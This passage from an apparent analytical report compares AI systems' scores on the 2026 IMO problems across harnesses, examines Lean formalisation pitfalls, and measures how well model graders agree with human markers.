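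Tools may have made some difference, since dots-note-3.0 could run Python. On Problem 3, a short program could test a proposed strategy for Xiang on thousands of random sticks and might find a stick where the strategy fails. NVIDIA's system had to notice the flaw by reasoning in prose. But Cline gave GPT-5.6 Sol the six problems with no tool except one for submitting its answer, and AI graders awarded it 42, taking its best attempt at each problem. These marks are less reliable than the coordinators', but they suggest that a strong enough model can get a high score without Python or an elaborate loop.

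That leaves the model's own mathematical ability, and the training behind it, as the most plausible source of the 12-point gap. The evidence is still thin, because the whole gap comes from two problems in one run. If NVIDIA's system had a 40% chance of solving each problem, it would still miss both 36% of the time. Its chance on Problem 3 was probably much lower than 40%, given how little the long search achieved, but only repeated runs could measure it.

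The two companies have released enough to allow a more direct test. Someone with enough GPUs could put dots3-note preview into NVIDIA's loop in place of the Nemotron checkpoints, keep the prompts and token limit the same, and run both versions on new problems. If the version with RedNote's model did much better, the difference would have to come from the model.

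## Tests of public models on the same problems

NVIDIA's run suggested that a perfect score depends more on the model than on the loop around it. Several groups have since given the 2026 problems to models that anyone can buy access to or download. Three of these models, all American, scored 42 without a harness built for mathematics. IMO coordinators marked none of the solutions, so the scores are less reliable than Huawei's and RedNote's. But the testers have published details that Huawei and RedNote have not, including prices and the results of repeated attempts.

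### Four proofs of each problem

The simplest test used no harness. The American company Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 5, which it introduced on 24 July. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model received each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. It had no tools and could use at most 256,000 tokens per attempt. Anthropic collected four independent solutions to each problem, or 24 in all.

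Anthropic had a model write a marking scheme for each problem and checked the schemes against published solutions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other Claude models then judged every proof. A proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts also marked one proof per problem and gave each proof 7 points. Anthropic had decided in advance which six proofs the experts would see, so nobody could pick the best of the four proofs for each problem.

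This test is the best public evidence of how reliably an AI system solves these problems. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, all 24 would succeed only 8% of the time, so the real rate is probably at least 90%. The test is weaker evidence about any single problem. For example, if Claude Opus 5 had a 60% chance of solving Problem 3 on each attempt, it would still succeed on all four attempts 13% of the time.

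The perfect record also has two small caveats. At least one attempt ran out of tokens, and Anthropic replaced it with a new one at a lower effort setting, which makes the model reason more briefly. Experts saw only six of the 24 proofs, and only AI models checked the other 18. If three of the 24 were flawed, a random sample of six would miss all three about 40% of the time.

The 24 proofs used at most about 6.1 million tokens. NVIDIA's system used 2.31 billion and failed on Problems 3 and 6. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Claude Opus 5, so each of its tokens may take much more computation than one from NVIDIA's model. Still, a strong enough model seems not to need a long search.

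In *MathArena* (2025), human graders gave public models less than 40% of the points on the 2025 problems. The project behind the paper doesn't seem to have published any results for the 2026 olympiad, though it would be a good source of independent marks because it has no model to sell.

### What a run costs

To find the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score, Cline gave the problems to eight models. Each model had only one tool, for submitting its final solution. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders could consult a marking scheme and reference solutions, including some in Lean.

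| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
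| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

More expensive models did not reliably score higher. Claude Fable 5 cost five times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored one point less, while GLM 5.2 cost about 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash and scored nine points less.

Cline's headline result was that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Both figures are favorable to the model. Cline ran every model several times and counted its best attempt at each problem, but the price covers only the best single run, so the 30 points may have cost more than 12 cents. The price also excludes the runs Cline used to find and fix faults in its own software during the test.

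The score also includes nine points for incomplete solutions, because DeepSeek V4 Flash fully solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5. Cline's graders may have been generous with such points. On Problem 6 they gave unfinished proofs from four models 2 to 4 points each. The coordinators seem to have given little partial credit on that problem, and they gave NVIDIA's attempt 1 point. If each of the four proofs had earned 1 point, DeepSeek V4 Flash would still have won gold with 29 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro would have dropped to silver with 28 and 27.

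DeepSeek V4 Flash is a useful comparison for RedNote's system because it is almost the same size as dots3-note preview. It has 284 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for each token. According to Cline, DeepSeek didn't train it specifically for olympiad problems. If RedNote's contest model kept the preview's design, most of its 12-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash probably came from its training, its proof cycle or both.

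### The same model in different harnesses

Cline gave every model the same harness, while *AutoFyn Technical Report* covers tests that also varied the harness. The testers ran five models on their providers' websites, in the providers' coding agents and in AutoFyn, a harness the testers had built. The report gives totals for the coding agents and AutoFyn.

AutoFyn works in rounds. A lead agent reads notes from earlier rounds and sends other agents to explore approaches, plan a proof, write it and review it. The lead agent then saves what they learned, and the next round starts in a fresh session with only the saved material. This keeps a long run from filling the model's context with failed attempts.

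AutoFyn also runs computations to look for errors, such as searching small cases for a counterexample to a claim in the proof.

A proof got 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A strong model that had not written the proofs audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* describes a similar comparison in which the models had to write their proofs in Lean. A problem counted as solved only if the proof checker accepted the proof. The baseline was OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in its /Goal mode. Humanize adds an independent reviewer that sees the problem and the finished proof but not the writer's reasoning. The reviewer lists specific faults, and the writer revises the proof until the reviewer accepts it or the run reaches its limits.

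In the table, the two AutoFyn columns give points out of 42, and the two Humanize columns give problems solved out of six. A blank cell means no result was reported for that combination.

| Model | AutoFyn tests: provider's agent | AutoFyn tests: AutoFyn | Humanize tests: Codex | Humanize tests: Humanize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | | |
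| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | | |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | | |
| Kimi K3 | | | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | | | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | | | 2 | 4 |

GLM 5.2 gained the most points from AutoFyn, but it also had the most room to improve. It gained 53% of the points it had missed without AutoFyn, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for Claude Sonnet 5.

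These three models never solved Problem 3, and each of their scores is an average over three runs. The other five problems are worth 35 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within a fraction of a point of that in AutoFyn, so the harness made it very reliable on the problems it could solve.

Neither comparison shows which part of the harness helped. AutoFyn and the coding agents differ in running time, tools, access to outside material and number of agents. Humanize's runs use more computation than a single agent, so a baseline with the same computation might have closed some of the gap.

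*Magenta* tests feedback more directly, using K2-Horizon-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, to work out the mathematics. When Magenta discarded every failed proof and started afresh, it solved only one of the six problems, despite making 8 to 16 attempts at each. It solved all six when it instead returned Lean's error messages so that the models could correct their work, with an average of 5.7 corrections to the mathematics per problem. Feedback therefore seems to have helped more than additional attempts.

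Magenta used its 7-billion-parameter model alongside other models, so the result doesn't show that a model of that size can earn 42 points by itself. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the Lean statements, DeepSeek V4 Flash acted as a judge, and a separate prover wrote the Lean proofs. The prover could have filled in steps that the small model left out. The developers found a gap between the prose explanations and the formal proofs, so Magenta's final check compares the two.

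Tools matter more for Lean proofs than for prose proofs. In provisional results on 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate math contest, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3 when the Humanize developers called the model directly and 46 when it worked in Codex, probably because a model without tools can't run Lean and see the errors it reports. Claude Opus 5 needed no tools for its 24 prose proofs.

A harness can also lower a model's accuracy. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compares harnesses on tasks that require reasoning over long inputs, not on olympiad problems. In OpenCode, a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 94% to 96% on one task and fell from 44% to 0% on another. Weaker models tended to gain more from their best harness, but no harness helped on every task.

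### Why the same model gets different scores

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 in Cline's test and solved all six problems in Lean, but it scored 40 in Codex in the AutoFyn tests. The loss of 2 points suggests that it essentially solved every problem but left a minor flaw in one or two proofs, because a proof that lacked an essential step would have lost all 7 points under the AutoFyn marking standard.

Retries could account for a difference of this size. The score of 40 appears to come from a single run, while Cline's method allows a tester to take the best of three attempts at each problem. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a flawless proof 95% of the time, all six proofs would be flawless about 74% of the time in a single run, and more than 99% of the time with the best of three attempts.

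The tests also used different graders. Cline relied on AI models, which may have missed a flaw that the AutoFyn auditors or the medallists would have penalised. In the Humanize tests, Lean would have rejected a proof with a gap, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to repair any gaps before a problem counted as solved. A model writing in prose can submit a proof with an undetected gap.

GPT-5.6 Sol also makes mistakes on short-answer contest questions, which are mostly much easier than olympiad problems. *Magenta* reports that the model answered 85% of 93 such questions correctly in Codex, while Claude Opus 5 answered 99% correctly with one attempt at each. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect olympiad scores are therefore better evidence that it can solve olympiad problems than that it does so reliably.

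Kimi K3's scores vary more. Deedy Das credited four systems, including Kimi K3, with 42 points. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) repeats the figure without naming a grader or mentioning how many attempts each system had.

Kimi K3 fully solved four problems in Cline's test, even counting its best attempts, and four in Codex. It solved all six only with Humanize. Das's figure could equally reflect a good harness, lucky runs or lenient marking. Without the proofs or the grader's name, it adds little to the other tests.

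GLM 5.2's results are more consistent. It scored 21 in Cline's test and averaged 20.7 in its provider's coding agent, although the two groups used different software and graders. Its low starting score was therefore probably not just bad luck, which makes its jump to 32.0 in AutoFyn more convincing.

### Repeating the tests

Outsiders can check several of these results in ways they can't check Celia's. Cline has released the models' solutions and records of their runs. The AutoFyn testers have put their marked proofs, audits and run records in the public archive for a companion study, *Beyond the model* (Hasan, Dutta and Moon, 2026). Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek models have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them again even if the companies stop offering them.

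The 2026 problems become a less useful test as new models come out. Solutions were online by 17 July, and a model trained after that date may have learned them. Most of the tests described here avoid this risk. The five models in the AutoFyn tests finished training before the exams, and Anthropic gives May 2026 as Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff. The Humanize developers acknowledge that they can't rule out that their closed models had learned the solutions.

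A model can also find published solutions while it works. Cline gave its models no way to browse the internet and checked the records for signs of browsing. The AutoFyn testers say their harnesses differed in access to outside material, among other things, so it is less certain that their models worked without the solutions. But their three weaker models probably didn't find them, because the solutions would have helped with Problem 3.

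Humanize has another possible leak. After it solves a mathematics problem, it stores the theorem and useful intermediate results in a library that later runs can search. The developers say that their chemistry library leaves out the test problems, but they don't say the same for mathematics. If the library already held results from GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs when Kimi K3 started, they could explain part of Kimi K3's rise from four problems to six. The developers have released a copy of the library, so someone could check whether it contains such results.

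Most of the testers also had a product to promote. Anthropic tested its own model, and Cline and the AutoFyn and Humanize developers tested models in their own software. Huawei and RedNote had similar interests, but they had to submit their proofs by a deadline, before the coordinators marked them. An unofficial tester can see the marks, change the prompt or repair the software, run the test again and then decide what to publish. Anthropic chose its proofs in advance, which guarded against picking the best ones from that test, but readers can't tell whether it ran other tests first.

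Even fair tests on these six problems could no longer rank the strongest models, because several already have full marks. Anthropic's system card also reports results on ArXivMath, questions that MathArena draws from new research papers each month. On the 49 questions from June 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7%, a difference of about two questions.

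## Proofs of the 2026 problems checked by computer

Most unofficial scores depend on graders, who may overlook a mistake. A proof written in Lean is very unlikely to contain a wrong step because software checks each one, but the Lean version of a problem may not mean the same as the exam problem. By 17 July, Axiom Math had published Lean proofs of all six problems, and other groups published theirs over the next three months.

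### What Lean checks

A Lean file states a theorem and then proves it. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the theorem's assumptions, earlier results and a few standard axioms.

A Lean file can still compile without proving the intended theorem. The word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with only a warning. A file can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part, or prove a slightly different theorem. Testers use extra software to catch these problems. The system described in *Magenta* uses SafeVerify, and the Humanize developers use a similar checker called Comparator.

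These programs compare a proof with a Lean statement, not with the exam paper. Here is one way to state Problem 6, about the repeating sequence, in Lean:

```lean
theorem imo2026_p6 (a : ℕ → ℕ) (h1 : 1 < a 1)
    (h : ∀ n ≥ 1, IsLeast
      {m | a n < m ∧ ∀ i, 1 ≤ i → i ≤ n → 1 < Nat.gcd m (a i)}
      (a (n + 1))) :
    ∃ T L : ℕ, 0 < T ∧ 0 < L ∧ ∀ n ≥ 1, a (n + T) = a n + L
```

The first line introduces the sequence, and the next three give the rule for each new term. The last line is the conclusion that, for some positive T and L, every term is L less than the term T places later.

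If the translator leaves out "0 < T ∧ 0 < L", T and L can both be 0, because Lean's ℕ includes zero. The conclusion then requires only that every term equal itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, which would be valid but would not solve Problem 6.

If a problem asks for an answer and a system can write it in any form, the system could also just restate the question. Problem 4 asks for the angles θ that let Mulan force a win, and a system could answer "the set of angles for which Mulan can force a win", which is correct but useless. A reader has to check that the Lean statement gives the angles explicitly, as 180°/n for whole numbers n ≥ 2.

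People often take conditions from a geometry diagram without noticing. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "D lies on BC", which can mean that D is anywhere on the line through B and C, on the segment between them, or on the segment but not at either end. Each reading can be written in valid Lean, and the problem may be provable under more than one.

### How often translations go wrong

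The MechGeo system translates geometry problems into Lean and proves them. A language model first writes the problem in a simplified geometry language, which a fixed program converts into Lean. A second model compares the result with the original, and the first model revises it if they don't match. The system then tries to prove the statement or refute it with a counterexample.

MechGeo translated 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean. All 43 statements were valid Lean, but 14 were false. MechGeo refuted those and proved the other 29. After experts corrected the 14, MechGeo proved them too. It also refuted two of the 14 geometry statements in an existing benchmark, so mistranslation isn't limited to MechGeo's own statements.

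Counterexamples only reveal statements that are false, so they can't catch one that is too easy. MechGeo would have proved the faulty version of Problem 6 without exposing the fault. Shen and colleagues therefore also had people check the IMO statements.

Faulty statements also occur in research mathematics. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports on four Lean submissions for one conjecture. One was a complete and correct proof, and another proved only partial results. The other two had major problems and did not formalise the conjecture.

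### AxiomProver

Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes AxiomProver as a "multi-agent ensemble" in which several AI agents work on a problem without human help. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof. If Axiom followed this procedure for the olympiad, AxiomProver both wrote and proved the Lean statements, so it is especially important for someone else to read them.

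It is less clear how the agents divide the work. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) describe AXLE, a service Axiom built to check proofs and extract individual theorems from Lean files. A tool like this would let agents work on separate parts of an argument, but AxiomProver may not be organised this way.

Axiom's records from the Putnam, the undergraduate contest, show roughly how much time and computation such proofs take. In December 2025, an official proctor gave Axiom the problems as each session began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 within the exam time and the other four over the following days. The table gives the records for the first three problems.

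| Putnam problem | Minutes | Tokens (millions) | Lines of Lean | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 | 7 | 652 | 23 |
| A2 | 185 | 6 | 556 | 26 |
| A3 | 165 | 8 | 1,333 | 78 |

A person checking a 1,333-line proof in Lean needs to read only the main statement and any new definitions it uses. For Problem 6, this would take a few minutes. Problems 3 and 4 take longer because they are games, so their statements have to define legal moves and what it means for a player to guarantee a result.

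### Magenta

AxiomProver's main product is a Lean proof. Magenta, a system released in September, produces a prose solution as well, and uses errors in the Lean proof to correct the prose. It works as follows:

1. A reasoning model solves the problem in prose and gives an answer.
2. A second model writes a Lean statement from the problem and that answer. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, and a statement judge, also a language model, compares it with the problem.
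3. A prover writes a Lean proof, using the prose solution as its plan.
4. If Lean or SafeVerify rejects the proof, an error judge decides what went wrong. If the mathematics is at fault, the reasoning model tries again with the error report. If the fault is only in the Lean code, the prover repairs it.

*Magenta* gives an example from the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers. The problem is to count the rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 6 that return every number to its place when applied six times. The reasoning model misread the number of applications as seven and got 1, because only the rearrangement that moves nothing works for seven.

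The Lean statement combined the correct six with the wrong answer, so it was false and couldn't be proved. The prover tried to prove the version with seven instead, but SafeVerify doesn't allow that change. The error judge then classified the failure as a mathematical error, and the reasoning model solved the problem again and got 396, which Lean confirmed.

The statement judge was right to approve the false statement, because its instructions are to check that the Lean code expresses the problem and the proposed answer, not that the answer is correct. If the judge replaced wrong answers with right ones, Lean could confirm a result that the reasoning model never found.

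The developers tested the system on 30 AIME problems with and without the judge. Without it, the system produced 11 Lean-checked results, five of which had the wrong answer. Three of those five proved an easier problem instead, one left out an essential part and one mistranslated the geometry. With the judge, the system produced 19 results, all with the right answer. That is a large improvement, though 19 correct results in a row would still be reasonably likely if the true error rate were 10%.

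This test also misses some bad translations, because it checks only the final answer, and a faulty statement can still contain the right one. Problems 1, 2 and 6 of the 2026 olympiad have no final answer, so such a test could not detect a bad translation of them.

For the olympiad, the developers added the final check that compares the prose with the Lean proof, and Magenta solved all six problems.

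The developers then had OpenAI's Codex and a former IMO medallist each mark the prose solutions. *Magenta* doesn't give either set of marks. It says Codex used the official marking scheme, which is surprising because the IMO keeps its schemes confidential.

The paper doesn't report a mark for the six prose solutions, but it prints them all, which is more useful. Magenta's solution to Problem 4 is quicker than the one in Chen's notes because Mulan needs one cut instead of two to get a multiple of θ in both pieces. For example, if θ is 36° and the triangle is equilateral, she splits one 60° angle into 12° and 48°. One piece then has an angle of 108° (3θ), and the other has an angle of 72° (2θ).

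Magenta's solution to Problem 2 uses coordinates to turn the three pairs of equal angles into equations, then combines the equations in a long calculation. It adds no circles or extra points to the figure. The calculation is tiring to check by hand, so this kind of argument benefits most from a computer check.

Magenta's solution to Problem 6 uses a far larger repeating distance L than necessary. When the first term is 15, an L of 30 is enough, but the solution uses the product of all whole numbers from 1 to about 6.6 quintillion. This choice is valid because the problem does not require the smallest L.

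*Magenta* came out two months after human solutions went online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The developers tested for memorised answers by rewording problems, but only for the AIME. The solution to Problem 3 uses much the same graph argument as Chen's notes, but that argument was the usual human approach, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model copied it.

### Other Lean results

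The table lists the known Lean results on the 2026 problems.

| System | Problems proved | Source of the Lean statements |
|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 6 | Axiom Math |
| Humanize with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | Axiom Math |
| Humanize with Kimi K3 | 6 | Axiom Math |
| Humanize with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | Axiom Math |
| Humanize with GLM-5.3 | 4 | Axiom Math |
| Magenta | 6 | A language model, with a second model as judge |
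| MechGeo | Problem 2 only | MechGeo, with a human audit |

The Humanize tests used Axiom's problem statements, so their results are directly comparable with Axiom's. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, had called for a common version of the problems, arguing that developers of formal systems who didn't use one deserved criticism.

Any mistake in Axiom's statements would affect all five results. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* acknowledges that its guarantee depends on faithful translations. Without Humanize, GLM-5.3, one of the weaker models, failed on four of the six problems. It would probably have solved any problem that a missing condition had made trivial, so most of the statements were probably not trivial. They could still differ from the exam problems in less obvious ways.

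Problem 2 is the easiest problem to misstate, so MechGeo's proof is useful as a separate translation of it. MechGeo can call outside software for the algebra in its proofs without relying on that software to be correct. For example, to prove x² = y² from x = y, the software finds the identity x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), and Lean only has to expand the right-hand side to check it. If the software makes a mistake, the two sides won't match and Lean will reject the step.

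Harmonic and ByteDance, whose Lean systems each solved five of the 2025 problems, don't seem to have announced any results on the 2026 ones.

### Compared with official grading

A Lean proof of a statement that accurately translates the problem is stronger evidence of correctness than a coordinator's mark, because people can miss small errors. For example, Chen's answer to Problem 5 leaves out f(x) = x. A marker in a hurry might not notice the omission, but nobody could prove the answer in Lean, because it is false.

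Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, whereas olympiad coordinators mark each solution out of 7 and can give points for unfinished work. Axiom claims 42 points by assuming that each Lean proof is worth full marks, but coordinators mark prose and have not marked these proofs. On the same assumption, DeepSeek V4 Pro's four Lean proofs would be worth 28 points, one short of gold. Cline's graders gave the model's prose solutions 30 points, including partial credit.

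A Lean proof also doesn't show how long a system took to produce it, or whether the system found the idea itself or translated a solution from the internet. Human solutions were online by 17 July, when Axiom's proofs were public. Nothing suggests that AxiomProver used them, but Axiom, unlike Huawei and RedNote, had no official deadline.

Lean versions of Huawei's and RedNote's proofs would add little to the case for their scores. The coordinators' full marks already make a serious error unlikely, and checking the proofs in Lean wouldn't settle the open questions about computing power, human help and the number of attempts.

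## How far automated grading agrees with human grading

Many AI systems use a model to choose which proof to submit, and most unofficial scores on the 2026 problems come from model graders. These graders agree with people fairly well on whether a proof is complete, but less well on partial credit. Different model graders also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more helps less than it might seem.

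### NVIDIA's two estimates

At the contest deadline, the verifier in NVIDIA's system scored the system's best proofs at about 32 points. Moshkov and colleagues later had a separate jury of three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) mark the proofs. The jury also gave them about 32 points, while the coordinators gave them 30. The extra points all came from Problems 3 and 6, where NVIDIA's submissions officially earned one point on each.

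Moshkov and colleagues see this as a blind spot that models share. Part of the gap may arise simply because neither estimate used the official marking scheme. Both estimates put the partial progress in the two proofs at about 4 points out of 14 instead of 2. Human markers without the scheme might also score it higher.

The internal estimate averages verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 and scales the result to 42 points. It wasn't designed to predict olympiad marks, so its close match with the jury's total may be partly luck.

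### The audit of 300 proofs

Moshkov and colleagues measured the error rates of NVIDIA's verifier on 300 proofs of their 30 development problems. They used the 25 proofs that the full system had accepted and 275 others with a range of verifier scores. A proof counted as correct if the model jury gave it 7 points. The published percentages imply that 123 proofs met this standard and 177 did not.

| Judgments needed to accept | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
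|---|---|---|
| All 16 (the contest rule) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 100 of 123 (81.3%) |
| At least 14 | 30 of 177 (17.0%) | 73 of 123 (59.4%) |
| At least 12 | 45 of 177 (25.4%) | 38 of 123 (30.9%) |

Lowering the requirement from 16 to 14 would admit 27 more correct proofs but also 28 more incorrect ones. Lowering it further to 12 would admit another 35 correct proofs and only 15 incorrect ones, but about a third of all accepted proofs would then be wrong, which is too many for a search that stops at the first proof it accepts. The audit deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so its rates are better for comparing rules than for predicting errors in a typical run.

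Two of the 25 accepted proofs, or 8%, fell short of full marks, so a false-accept rate of 1.1% doesn't mean that 99% of accepted proofs are correct. One lost a point for a minor logical formality. The other got 0 because it assumed that rearranging columns wouldn't matter, and a counterexample refutes the optimum it claimed to prove. SU-01, the Shanghai laboratory's model, made a similar mistake on the 2025 tiling problem. Reordering a grid's columns can, for example, split a rectangle that covers two neighbouring columns, even though each column keeps the same number of marked squares.

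All 16 judgments gave this false proof full marks, as did eight more from the general checkpoint, which was not on the contest panel. The proof would therefore have passed even if acceptance had required all 24 judgments to agree.

Another weakness of the audit is that it relied on a panel of models to decide which proofs were correct. If the panel missed the same error as the verifier, the audit counted a false accept as a correct one, so the true false-accept rate could be higher than 1.1%. The audit found 23 of 25 accepted proofs correct, which is at least close to the 13 of 14 that human experts found correct in another of NVIDIA's tests, though both samples are small.

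### Comparisons with human marks

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks given by 20 models with those given by human experts. Several of the researchers work in Huawei's Foundation Model Department. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors, most often logical gaps and misapplied theorems, meant to lower the mark by a chosen number of points. The experts and the models then marked the 48 resulting solutions. The researchers tested most of the models both with and without a reference solution and marking scheme.

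Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Two human experts reached a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%.

The table shows results for single marking attempts. The last column is the model's average mark when it had the reference material, minus the experts' average mark.

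| Grader | Agreement with reference material | Agreement without it | Average excess in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | +3.1 |

Taking the most common of 16 marks helped only a little. With reference material, every model stayed below 0.70, which Ospanov and colleagues use as a minimum standard. Without reference material, the best result was 0.53.

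Some models graded less accurately when given reference material. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up, but Kimi K2.5, a large model, also did worse. The test's design may have contributed, because each flawed solution is an edited copy of a correct one, and a model that compares it carelessly with the reference can miss the error. That could also explain why most models marked too generously when they had the reference. Proofs that a model writes from scratch look less like the reference, so this effect may be smaller on contest entries.

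Models do better when they only have to pass or fail a proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used 1,000 proofs marked by experts and counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. The models had a reference solution but no marking scheme. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Two much cheaper open models did about as well. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The models came close to the rate of about 90% that Ospanov and colleagues cite for agreement between human markers on such decisions.

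Grayzel then combined the grades of three cheap models on the full set. A majority vote passed 91% of the proofs that humans had passed, but about a quarter of its passes were wrong. When all three models had to agree, they passed 78% of the proofs that humans had passed, and about one in seven of their passes (45 of 310) were wrong.

In 32 of those 45 errors, humans had given the proof 4 or 5 points, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 and had to round up or down. Only 13 of the 310 passes were for proofs that humans had given 3 points or less.

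In some of the other disagreements, neither side was clearly wrong. When GPT-5.5 re-marked 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, its marks agreed with the humans' on 22 and with the three models' on 18. The result often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

### MathArena's jury

NVIDIA adapted its jury from a method that MathArena used for the 2026 USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the steps:

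1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a marking scheme from several reference solutions, and people revise it.
2. The same model rewrites every proof in a standard format without changing the mathematics, so that presentation has less influence on the marks.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each give a mark from 0 to 7. They can run code to check calculations.
4. If the marks are within one point of each other, the lowest counts. Otherwise, each model sees all three assessments and marks again, and the lowest new mark counts.
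5. People review every solution.

Marks of 7, 7 and 6 give a 6, while 7, 6 and 2 lead to a second round. MathArena takes the lowest mark because it has found that model judges grade too generously. A bug in the 2026 run set the threshold for a second round at two points instead of the one point MathArena recommends.

The human review found that small problems in the wording of the marking scheme often misled the models and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks. The review was less thorough on the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra. For those problems, the reviewers assumed that the three models had together found every error, so an error that all three missed would have gone undetected.

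NVIDIA's jury used the two-point threshold but had no marking scheme, rewritten proofs or code, so its estimate of 32 does not test MathArena's full method.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose each judge has a 20% chance of passing a flawed proof, and a panel accepts a proof only if every judge passes it. If the judges err independently, a panel of k judges has a 0.2ᵏ chance of accepting a flawed proof.

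Now suppose that 10% of flawed proofs contain an error that every judge misses. In the other 90%, each judge independently misses the error one time in nine. A single judge still passes 20% of flawed proofs, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the chance that all k judges pass a flawed proof is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ.

| Judges | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
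| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 16 | Almost 0 | 10.0% |

Adding a second judge helps in both cases. When errors are partly shared, further judges add almost nothing, because all of them miss the same 10%.

The correlation between two judges' errors in this example is 0.44. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, using 400 questions about which of two responses was better. The three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

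n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, this gives 1.4. The figure reflects how much random error remains after averaging the judges' verdicts and does not predict how accurate their vote will be. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of different Gemini models.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges when deciding how one sentence relates to another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. People often disagreed on these questions too, so some shared errors may reflect unclear questions. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Kohli tested models on mathematical proofs,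 so the exact figures may not apply to proof grading.

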